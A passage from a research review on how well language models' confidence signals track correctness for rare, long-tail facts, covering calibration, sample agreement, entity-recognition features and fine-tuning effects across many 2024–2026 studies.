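| Qwen2 7B | 82.3, 42.9 (39) | 78.0, 25.8 (52) | 74.8, 9.9 (65) |

The gap between confidence and accuracy widens from films to songs to players for all three models. From films to players, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell 60 points, but its confidence fell only 20. When Ni and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's answers within the sets by question popularity, the model was overconfident throughout, but the gap was narrower for more popular questions because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

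They also computed Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 to 1. On films, question popularity correlated with accuracy at 0.13 to 0.43 and with confidence at 0.21 to 0.41, depending on the model. On songs, relation popularity had the strongest correlation with accuracy for every model, at 0.40 to 0.54. Both accuracy and confidence therefore tend to rise with popularity, and the disagreement is about how strongly.

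The comparison between the three sets is weakened because they differ in more than popularity. A director, a performer and a city are different kinds of answer, and some kinds are easier to guess. Correlations within a set avoid this problem, but they are weak for basketball players, where the facts are rarest. In that set, the correlation between question popularity and accuracy was 0.12 for Llama 3, 0.01 for Qwen2 and 0.29 for GPT-3.5. This may be partly because nearly all the players are obscure, so their popularity varies little.

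One result on the players does support the view. Accuracy correlated with how well known the correct city was (0.22 to 0.35), but confidence hardly did (0.05 to 0.08). This would happen if a model often guessed a well-known city for a player it didn't recognise. It would be right whenever the player came from that city, and just as confident when he didn't.

Ni and colleagues also report that question popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy in seven of nine cases. They suggest that a familiar question makes a model more confident even when it doesn't know the answer. I put less weight on the seven-of-nine count than they do, because the two correlations have different maximums.

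Each answer is either right or wrong, which limits how strongly correctness can correlate with a popularity ranking. If no two subjects tie in popularity and a share p of answers is right, the correlation can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)). For GPT-3.5 on films, where p is 0.95, the maximum is 0.39.

### What the averaged probabilities measure

Mean token probability is closely related to sample agreement, since the same probabilities determine how often each answer comes up, but it is not a black-box signal. Averaging over tokens also gives a higher number than agreement would. Suppose a model writes a city's name in three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.99, where the last two are high because the first token nearly determines them. The mean is 0.78, but the chance that a sample produces the whole name is 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.38. GPT-3.5's 79% confidence about basketball players is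 therefore compatible with samples that often disagree. The size of this gap also depends on how many tokens the answer has, which differs between directors, performers and cities.

Ni and colleagues tested two text-only signals to predict whether an answer was right. The first was agreement with extra samples, ten for the open models and three for GPT-3.5. On films and songs, it predicted correctness about as well as token probability, and both were right 75% to 96% of the time. The second was the model's own verdict on whether it could answer the question. On songs, this verdict was right 40% of the time for Llama 3 and 30% for Qwen2, little better than assuming that every answer is correct. The basketball scores are hard to interpret because, for Llama 3 and Qwen2, every method did worse than predicting "wrong" each time would have done on the full set.

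### One family, asked about in two directions

An earlier experiment by the same group kept the type of answer fixed and appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested models on 1,513 facts about celebrities and their parents. For each fact, they asked both who the celebrity's mother or father is and who a child of that parent is. Text about a celebrity often names the parents, but few texts start from the parent, so the second question is rarer. The models had to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer.

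GPT-3.5 answered 58% of questions correctly in the common direction and 13% in the rare one. It was either "certain" and right or "uncertain" and wrong on 62% of the common questions and 68% of the rare ones. For GPT-3.5 Instruct, a related OpenAI model, those figures were 64% and 72%. Ni and colleagues conclude that models judge their knowledge better on less common questions.

The low accuracy explains most of this improvement. GPT-3.5 answered only 13% of the rare questions correctly, so a model that always said "uncertain" would have matched the outcome 87% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5. Its verdicts did 4 points better than the best constant reply on common questions and 19 points worse on rare ones. The reliability of a "certain" verdict matters most to a user, and it was lower on rare questions. When GPT-3.5 called an answer certain, the answer was wrong 37% of the time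 on common questions and 71% of the time on rare ones. For GPT-3.5 Instruct, the figures were 35% and 65%.

Token probability worked better. With a cutoff fitted on a fifth of the questions, it correctly indicated whether GPT-3.5's answer was right on 88% of the rare questions, and the share of answers that were confident but wrong fell from 13% to 3%. It achieved this by rating nearly every answer uncertain, which was sensible on these questions but only 1 point better than rating all of them uncertain.

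### A good curve that hides bad groups

A confidence signal can be well calibrated overall but badly wrong about obscure people. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) showed this with about 10,000 facts for each of three relations: a person's birth year, a company's founder and a song's composer. Chen and colleagues took the facts from YAGO, a database similar to Wikidata, and measured popularity by backlinks.

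They computed confidence with a form of SelfCheckGPT. A second model estimates how likely each extra sample is to contradict the first answer, and confidence is 1 minus the average of these estimates.

On the birth years of 5,000 people, the confidence of Mistral 7B, a small open model, closely matched its accuracy at each level. When Chen and colleagues split the same people by popularity on Wikipedia, calibration was worse for the little-known ones. Calibration differed more by nationality. It was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Calibration therefore depends on more than popularity, although nationality may partly reflect how much the training text contains about people from each country.

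The Brier score can be divided into three parts that separate this problem from ordinary miscalibration. Let S be the confidence in an answer and let Y be 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Let C be the accuracy of all answers that have the same confidence S, and let Q be this particular answer's true chance of being right. Then

average of (S − Y)² = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of (Q − Y)²

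The first term on the right is the calibration loss, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if someone knows each answer's true chance of being correct.

Suppose a signal gives 60% confidence to each of 1,000 answers. Half are about famous people and have a 90% chance of being right, and half are about obscure people and have a 30% chance. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the calibration loss is 0. Every answer's true chance is 30 points away from 60%, so the grouping loss is 0.3² = 0.09. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15, so the total loss is 0.24. Rescaling the score can't remove the grouping loss, because it would move all 1,000 answers together. Removing it requires other information, such as who is famous.

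The estimates of grouping loss were much smaller than the curves suggest. For Mistral's birth years, the loss means that an answer's true chance of being correct typically differs by only about 3 points from the average for answers with the same score. Chen and colleagues could estimate only a lower bound, because their method sorts answers into groups and misses any variation within a group. Calibration curves also give a confidence level with few answers the same visual weight as one with thousands. The poor calibration for Indian and Chinese people may therefore come from a small number of confident answers, which are also the ones that would mislead someone.

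### Stated confidence against sampling

Chen and colleagues compared this sampling method with stated confidence, using a prompt from Tian and colleagues' work. The Brier scores in Chen and colleagues' study exceed the usual maximum of 1, apparently because they count the squared error for both "right" and "wrong". The table halves them to fit the usual scale, on which always giving 50% confidence scores 0.25.

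| Model and signal | Birth year | Founder | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, stated confidence | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA 7B, sampling | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B, stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, sampling | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Stated confidence did worse than sampling in every case, and for Mistral it was close to the worst possible. On birth years, calibration loss made up 0.70 of Mistral's score of 0.75, a typical gap of 83 percentage points between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right. Mistral must have been confident nearly always and right only rarely. Sampling was far better for Mistral, but for LLaMA it was no better than always giving 50% confidence.

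Sampling leads on birth years mostly because its scores were low where accuracy was low. After Chen and colleagues rescaled both signals on questions with known answers, Mistral scored 0.056 with stated confidence and 0.051 with sampling. On composers, its gap remained substantial, at 0.17 with stated confidence and 0.10 with sampling. For LLaMA on composers, rescaled stated confidence did better than sampling.

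### Inflated numbers and better ranking on PopQA

These were small models from 2023. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 newer models, with up to 123 billion parameters, on PopQA and three other sets of questions. The models were most accurate on SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, and least accurate on PopQA, where they scored nearly 50 points lower. The table shows averages for the models tuned to follow instructions.

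| Signal | ECE on SciQ | ECE on PopQA | AUROC on SciQ | AUROC on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Calibration was much worse on PopQA, as this view predicts, and it worsened more for stated confidence than for P(True). Two small reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an even higher ECE for stated confidence, 0.71. Xia and colleagues read P(True) from token probabilities. They did not test sample agreement because their method relies on comparing repeated answers.

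Stated confidence and P(True) both had a higher AUROC on PopQA than on SciQ or TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, stated confidence scored 0.59 and P(True) 0.69. A model's confidence in its answers about rare facts can therefore be far too high and still help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

However, that order may mainly reflect the questions. PopQA mixes famous and obscure subjects and easy and hard relations, so a signal can score well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Xia and colleagues illustrated this by simulating questions that ranged evenly from impossible to certain. A predictor that used each question's difficulty but ignored the answer had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost perfect calibration. On PopQA itself, their version of P(IK), which depends only on the question, scored 0.82, slightly more than P(True).

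An AUROC of 0.80 on PopQA thus doesn't show that P(True) can separate right from wrong answers about equally obscure people. That would require computing the AUROC within a narrow band of popularity.

### Any noisy signal looks overconfident on hard questions

The widening gap between confidence and accuracy may not be caused by rarity itself. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy indicator of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a signal equals 0.4 plus half the model's accuracy. The signal would be 85% when accuracy is 90%, which is slightly underconfident, but 50% when accuracy is 20%, which is 30 points overconfident. Questions about rare facts are hard, so this signal would be most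 overconfident on them even if rarity had no effect beyond making questions harder.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in 11 models. Its LifeEval test involves no obscure facts and varies only in difficulty. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability.

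With a margin of 1 year, the models' average stated confidence was 34%, but the true probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence adjusts fully and 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. The average was 0.73 for six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models.

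The same calculation is possible for the films and basketball players that Ni and colleagues used in 2025. From films to players, overconfidence rose by 0.67 points for each point of accuracy lost in GPT-3.5, 0.48 in Llama 3 and 0.77 in Qwen2. Chat models produce similar values on a task with no rare facts, though the comparison is rough because the signals differ. The increase from films to players is therefore weak evidence that rarity has an effect beyond difficulty.

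Confidence may still fail more on rare facts than on other hard questions. In LifeEval, the question itself shows its difficulty, since guessing within 1 year is clearly harder than guessing within 20. But nothing in "Where was this player born?" shows how rarely the answer appeared in the training text, so a model has to work that out from its own knowledge. Reasoning models may therefore adjust well on LifeEval and still fail on obscure facts. The high ECE of Xia and colleagues' two reasoning models on PopQA fits this, but those models were much smaller than the ones that did well on LifeEval.

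### Trying to separate rarity from difficulty

A clean test would check whether a model is more confident about rare facts than about common facts when it is equally accurate on both. The closest experiments hold something other than accuracy fixed.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, varied how famous the wrong options in multiple-choice questions were, while keeping the questions and correct answers the same. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter. Across 22 open models, accuracy fell from 45% when the chosen option was obscure to 3% when it was famous, but confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59.

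Much of that fall comes from the design. Only 4% to 10% of the correct answers were in the most famous category, so a famous choice was nearly always wrong. Changes in overall accuracy are a fairer measure. When more famous options replaced randomly chosen wrong ones, accuracy fell from 65% to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63% to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but stayed at 45% for Llama 3 8B. Fame pulls some models toward wrong answers, but Abdallah and colleagues measured confidence only on the open models. They also found that models chose "None of the above" only 11% of the time when it was correct, which is another reason to doubt that this option helps with rare facts.

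*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares errors that models made with high confidence on PopQA and TriviaQA. The two sets of errors differ only in the popularity of the facts, which are rarer in PopQA. On TriviaQA, fewer than 8.3% of the correct answers ranked below 100th when the model's possible continuations were ordered by likelihood. On PopQA the share was 35% for Mistral 7B and 19% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a model is confidently wrong about a rare fact, the correct answer is therefore often so unlikely that drawing more samples would probably not produce it.

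### Models from 2026

Most of this evidence comes from older models, and at least one newer model behaves differently. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three bands by the number of facts Wikidata lists about them. It measured recall, the share of the known facts a model produced, and precision, the share of what it produced that was right. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 47% on the most popular entities to 34% on the least popular, but its precision rose from 62% to 69%. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the older pattern, with precision falling from 48% to 37%.

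Some of the strongest models still overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from documents, and found that they routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers in that range, while the confidence stated by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied more. The questions were not specifically about rare facts. But a model that states about 95% confidence for every answer will be most overconfident on the subjects it knows least about, because its accuracy is lowest there.

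## The view that the signals track familiarity or consistency, not correctness

A third view holds that confidence signals mainly measure familiarity or consistency, not a model's chance of being right. On this view, stated confidence and self-evaluation largely reflect whether the model recognises the name in the question, while sample agreement reflects how strongly the model favours one answer. The distinction hardly matters for common facts, because a model that recognises a film star's name has usually learned the basic facts about her too, and its most frequent answer is usually right.

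The difference between familiarity and correctness matters most when a model's training text covers a person or thing only partly. Suppose the text mentions a footballer in hundreds of match reports, none of which gives his birthplace. A signal that depends on his name will be high because the name is familiar, but the model's answer about his birthplace will be a guess. Ni and colleagues found a hint of this in their 2025 data, where a question's popularity usually correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy.

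A signal that tracks familiarity or consistency rather than correctness can still score fairly well. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about each of three groups of people, and its confidence is high whenever the name is familiar.

| People | Right answers | Wrong answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 90 | 10 | High |
| Half known | 30 | 70 | High |
| Unknown | 5 | 95 | Low |

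There are 125 × 175 = 21,875 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 120 × 95 = 11,400 pairs and ties in 120 × 80 + 5 × 95 = 10,075, so the AUROC is (11,400 + 5,037.5)/21,875 = 0.75. But the AUROC is 0.5 within each group, and 70 of the 80 wrong answers with high confidence are about half-known people.

### Features that respond to familiar names

Name recognition can be detected inside some open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied it with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every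 fact wrong.

Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them worked for all four kinds of entity. One responded to "Michael Jordan", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". They became active at the end of the name, before the model began its answer.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the model ran. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature made the model invent details about a non-existent athlete, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss, but only slightly reduced refusals across the 100 questions. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

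The way the model retrieves facts partly explains this effect. Certain components, called attention heads, copy information about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. The unknown-name feature weakened this copying, and the known-name feature strengthened it.

In one test that resembles a black-box signal, they asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". The smaller Gemma favoured "yes" even for unknown entities. Turning up the known-name feature pushed it slightly further toward "yes", so the reply depends at least partly on name recognition.

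These experiments provide little evidence about entities the model only partly knows. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities about which the model got exactly one fact right, and they counted an entity as known even if the model got two facts right and several wrong. The features therefore indicate whether a model can recall something about an entity, rather than whether it can recall the fact in question.

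### A default refusal that a familiar name switches off

Researchers who traced the circuits of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 found a related mechanism. In a chat, the model's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for known entities and known answers suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, this suppression lets the model answer "basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model apologises. The researchers could make it name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess, by turning up the known-answer features.

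In the same work, the model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, but for Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Several known-entity features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the default refusal even though the model couldn't name one of his papers.

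This is a single example, and the circuit explains only part of the behaviour, since turning up the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. But if the mechanism is common, it blocks many guesses about unknown people but not guesses about half-known ones. A user who gets an answer would then learn mainly that the name was familiar to the model.

### What a stated number reflects

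Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high stated confidence. Two chat models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, answered questions from PopQA and two other sets, then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers repeated the rating step with the true answer in place of the model's own. They concentrated on cases where the model rated its own wrong answer far higher than the true one.

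In these cases, about 3,000 internal connections, less than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of the preference for ratings of 70 or more over ratings of 30 or less. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference on PopQA and on a set of questions from web searches. In Qwen2.5, eight of the ten most important components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other sets, one of which consists of exam questions. A mechanism that changes so little with the subject would probably inflate confidence about rare facts as readily as about common ones.

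Adjusting the top ten components during the rating step greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2's Brier score also fell, from 0.50 to 0.16. However, a model that gets a fifth of its answers right could achieve an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16 by always stating 20% confidence. The improvement may therefore come from lowering every confidence rating, without making the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

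This evidence also does not show that these components raise confidence regardless of correctness. Zhao and colleagues identified them only from wrong answers where inserting the true answer lowered the confidence rating. For some other wrong answers, inserting the true answer raised the rating.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight larger models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Kimi K2. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. It later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". One of the question sets was a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA.

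Stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference in AUROC averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. In the four models that don't reason before answering, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

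Part of this gap could arise even if confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will predict the choice to answer or withhold almost perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the same four models, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

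Kumaran did not sort questions by popularity, and being ready to stand by an answer is different from recognising a name. The results do support the broader claim that a large part of stated confidence is unrelated to truth. Stated confidence still predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons with reasoning models.

### Guesses learned from unfamiliar examples

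If a model lacks the relevant knowledge, something else has to determine its answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to fine-tuning, the later training on example questions and answers. Some of those examples require facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. It can't easily learn each of these answers, but it can reduce its average error on them with a single blind guess:

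P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples i

where sᵢ is the target for example i. In ordinary fine-tuning, P_unf is simply the mix of answers that the unfamiliar examples had. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions. In one version, the correct letters were evenly spread over A to D. In the other, the unfamiliar examples had only B and C as answers, in equal numbers. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

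Fine-tuning examples would also affect sample agreement, which Kang and colleagues did not measure. If the correct letters in the test are evenly spread, both models answer a quarter of unfamiliar questions correctly. But the first model's answers have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 nats and the second's only ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Over many samples, the top answer's share would be about 25% for the first model and 50% for the second, so the second would appear twice as confident only because of its fine-tuning examples.

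The fallback can also be a refusal. On TriviaQA, a model trained to answer "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A model trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers on random examples gave the reply equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Reinforcement learning had similar effects. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, but declined to answer them when doing so scored 0.

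They also trained models to judge whether a given answer was correct, which is essentially the task in self-evaluation. When the unfamiliar training examples all had correct answers, the model increasingly judged unfamiliar answers correct, and when those examples all had wrong answers, it judged unfamiliar answers wrong. A verdict of "true" on an obscure fact may therefore reflect the mix of labels in the training data and contain no information about that fact. The Qwen model that judged nearly all claims true in the SPANUQ experiment may have learned such a default.

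### Famous, obscure and invented athletes

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compares familiarity, agreement and correctness on the same names, using four models from the Polish Bielik family with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The study covers 42 famous athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones with plausible Polish names. Brzezinka asked in Polish for a one-sentence answer about who each person was and sampled five answers per name at temperature 0.7. Claude models then grouped the answers by meaning, graded those about famous athletes, and checked all of them for refusals and hedges.

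The 2,520 answers included two refusals, both from the 11-billion-parameter model, and one hedge. In the rest, the models described the person they were asked about, even when that person didn't exist.

Brzezinka measured how widely activity in a model's layer spread across its neurons at the end of the question. This measure distinguished famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the model. For famous against real but obscure athletes, the AUROC was 0.97 or higher, so the result doesn't depend on made-up names looking odd. Even the smallest model scored 0.95 on famous against invented athletes, although under strict grading it answered correctly in all five samples for none of the 42 famous athletes, compared with 19 for the largest model. Under lenient grading, the counts were 6 and 33.

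The same internal measure did not reliably separate right from wrong answers about famous athletes. In the largest model, its AUROC was 0.68, against 0.70 for the entropy of the answer's first token. Brzezinka points out that the measure can detect when a model has never encountered a name, but not when the model is about to credit Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

Semantic entropy, the only black-box signal in the study, gave a different pattern. With five samples, its maximum is ln 5 = 1.61 nats.

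| Bielik model | AUROC, famous vs invented | AUROC, famous vs obscure | AUROC, correct vs wrong | Mean entropy: famous, obscure, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.83 | – | 0.91, 1.49, 1.42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.59, 1.25, 1.12 |
| 7 billion | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67, 1.47, 1.06 |
| 11 billion | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.26, 1.29, 0.97 |

The column for correct against wrong answers pools all 126 names, so it is weaker evidence that entropy tracks correctness than it appears. Under strict grading, the largest model's wrong group contained only 23 famous athletes and up to 84 obscure and invented ones, so much of its 0.87 may come from separating famous people from everyone else. For the 4.5-billion-parameter model, only two famous athletes counted as correct, so its 0.78 is very weak evidence.

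The largest model's answers about famous athletes were also more consistent than their accuracy warranted. Their mean entropy was 0.26, below the 0.50 that results when four answers agree and one differs. But the model made at least one error about 23 of the 42 athletes under strict grading, or 9 under lenient grading. The true figure is probably closer to 9, since the strict grader could mark answers wrong when the length limit had cut them short. Some invented details therefore seem to recur across samples.

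Invented athletes had lower entropy than obscure real ones in all four models. If agreement measured familiarity, the invented athletes should have had higher entropy, because they are the least familiar. Agreement therefore tracks consistency, which is separate from familiarity. Perhaps an invented name that resembles a famous one leads a model to the same stock biography each time.

Polish-language prompts do not prevent refusals. Brzezinka asked two of Google's Gemma 4 models the same questions. The 12-billion-parameter version refused in all five samples for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The smaller version did not consistently refuse for any athlete. Whether recognition affects what a user sees therefore depends on how developers trained the model.

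The study has substantial limits. Brzezinka also tested cities, writers and musicians, but collected sampled answers only for athletes. The largest Bielik model has 11 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. With 42 names per group, the AUROC of 0.83 for distinguishing famous from invented athletes has a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.91. Asking for one-sentence answers may have discouraged the Bielik models from admitting ignorance. Only Claude models did the grading. Brzezinka did not test stated confidence or self-evaluation.

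### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Developers could try to fix the problem by rewarding a model for confidence that matches its accuracy. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and each test used categories absent from the training questions.

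Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Then H is 0.17 and consistency is 0.88, whichever option is correct. Accuracy is 0.97 if the model favours the correct option and 0.01 if it favours a wrong one.

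The average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 when the untrained models stated a percentage and 0.73 after training. But on new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). When the model reliably chose a wrong option, it often predicted high accuracy. It never predicted less than 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

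Arithmetic gave the opposite result, where the models' predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, since both involved simple operations on whole numbers. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in medicine or academic subjects, their predictions tracked consistency again. Across all the tests, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely predictions matched consistency.

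Yax and colleagues conclude that a model can learn its own track record on a subject, much as an outside observer could. On subjects the training did not cover, its predictions of whether it is right depend on how settled its answer is. On this account, training doesn't teach a model to recognise its confident mistakes on those subjects.

In this experiment, Yax and colleagues measured distance from the questions used to train confidence, not how rare the facts were in pretraining. Still, obscure facts are so numerous and varied that no set of training questions could closely resemble most of them, so such training probably provides only consistency on the long tail. The experiment used only small models and multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The trained predictions came from an added component that reads the model's internal state, so they are not a black-box signal.

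### How the other two views can reply

Supporters of the first view, that the signals are still useful as warnings, can accept most of these findings. Their theory doesn't require a model to have access to the truth, and if a model is calibrated, consistency is what a user should measure. In Yax and colleagues' experiment, the predictions followed consistency on new medical topics but still had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. The Bielik models' answers about obscure real athletes were scattered, as the first view predicts, with entropies of 1.25 to 1.49 nats, close to the maximum.

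They can also point to signals that go beyond name recognition. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that is active in text about undisclosed or unknown information. With refusals excluded, the feature's strength just before an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In Kumaran's experiment, all eight models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so even a signal of readiness to commit contains some information about correctness.

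Supporters of the second view, that confidence fails most where facts are rarest, raise a different objection. If confidence depends on how familiar a name is, overconfidence should peak on half-known people and fall again on unknown ones, because an unfamiliar name should lower confidence. But in Ni and colleagues' 2025 data, the gap between confidence and accuracy was largest for basketball players, the most obscure subjects. Supporters of the third view could answer that a player with a Wikipedia article in a few languages is half known, and that Ni and colleagues did not test truly unfamiliar names.

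The two views also make different predictions about equally rare facts. Suppose the training text mentions a prime minister's primary school and a handball player's primary school once each. If the rarity of the fact determines how far confidence exceeds accuracy, a model should be about equally overconfident about both. If the familiarity of the name matters more, the model should be more confident about the prime minister's school even when it is no more likely to be right. However, a wrong answer about the prime minister may also come from a fact that the model stored but failed to recall.

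## Do wrong answers about rare facts vary or repeat?

Sample agreement can expose a wrong answer only if the model answers differently when asked again. A model that names the same wrong birthplace ten times out of ten gets the same agreement score as one that names the right birthplace every time. Agreement is therefore useful on long-tail facts only if models tend to vary their answers when they haven't learned a fact, which depends mostly on the guesses available to them.

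### How often two guesses match

A model that lacks a fact still gives some probability to each possible answer. These probabilities are its fallback distribution. Kang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can shape it, and the words of the question shape it too. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two samples match is

pairwise agreement = Σ pᵢ²

because both samples must land on the same answer. For a birthday guessed evenly over 365 days, this is 365 × (1/365)², or about 0.003. Now suppose the question is where a little-known Norwegian handball player was born, and the model gives Oslo 50%, Bergen 20%, Trondheim 10% and twenty smaller towns 1% each. Pairwise agreement is then 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.002, or about 0.30. The model knows nothing about the player in either case, but its guesses match about a hundred times as often when the question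 is about a place.

If the model is calibrated, a sampled answer is right with probability Σ pᵢ², which is also the probability that two sampled answers match (30% in the example). Agreement is therefore misleading only when the fallback distribution is more concentrated than the distribution of the true answers.

### The effect of temperature

Researchers often sample at a temperature below 1, which concentrates the distribution. For answers that consist of a single token, temperature T changes each probability to

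pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, this squares each probability and rescales. The formula is only approximate for longer answers, because temperature acts on each token in turn. The table gives the chance that samples match for three kinds of guess.

| Guess | 2 samples match, T = 1 | 2 samples match, T = 0.5 | 15 samples match, T = 1 | 15 samples match, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday, 365 equal dates | 0.003 | 0.003 | about 0 | about 0 |
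| Birthplace, as above | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00003 | 0.06 |
| Two answers, 80% and 20% | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.035 | 0.40 |

Changing the temperature doesn't affect the birthday guesses, which are evenly spread, but it has a large effect on the birthplace guesses. At T = 0.5, two sampled birthplaces match 70% of the time, but if the original probabilities were calibrated, a sampled birthplace would be right only 44% of the time.

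The last row shows that a study can easily count an ordinary mistake as a repeated error. Suppose a calibrated model splits its probability 80/20 on 1,000 questions, so that its likelier answer is wrong on 200 of them. If a repeated error means fifteen identical wrong samples, about 7 of the 200 count at temperature 1 and about 81 at temperature 0.5, although the model's underlying probabilities are the same. With ten samples at temperature 0.7, another common setting, about 55 count. Rates of repeated error are therefore not comparable between studies with different settings, and a low temperature makes the problem look worse.

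### Errors that survive fifteen samples

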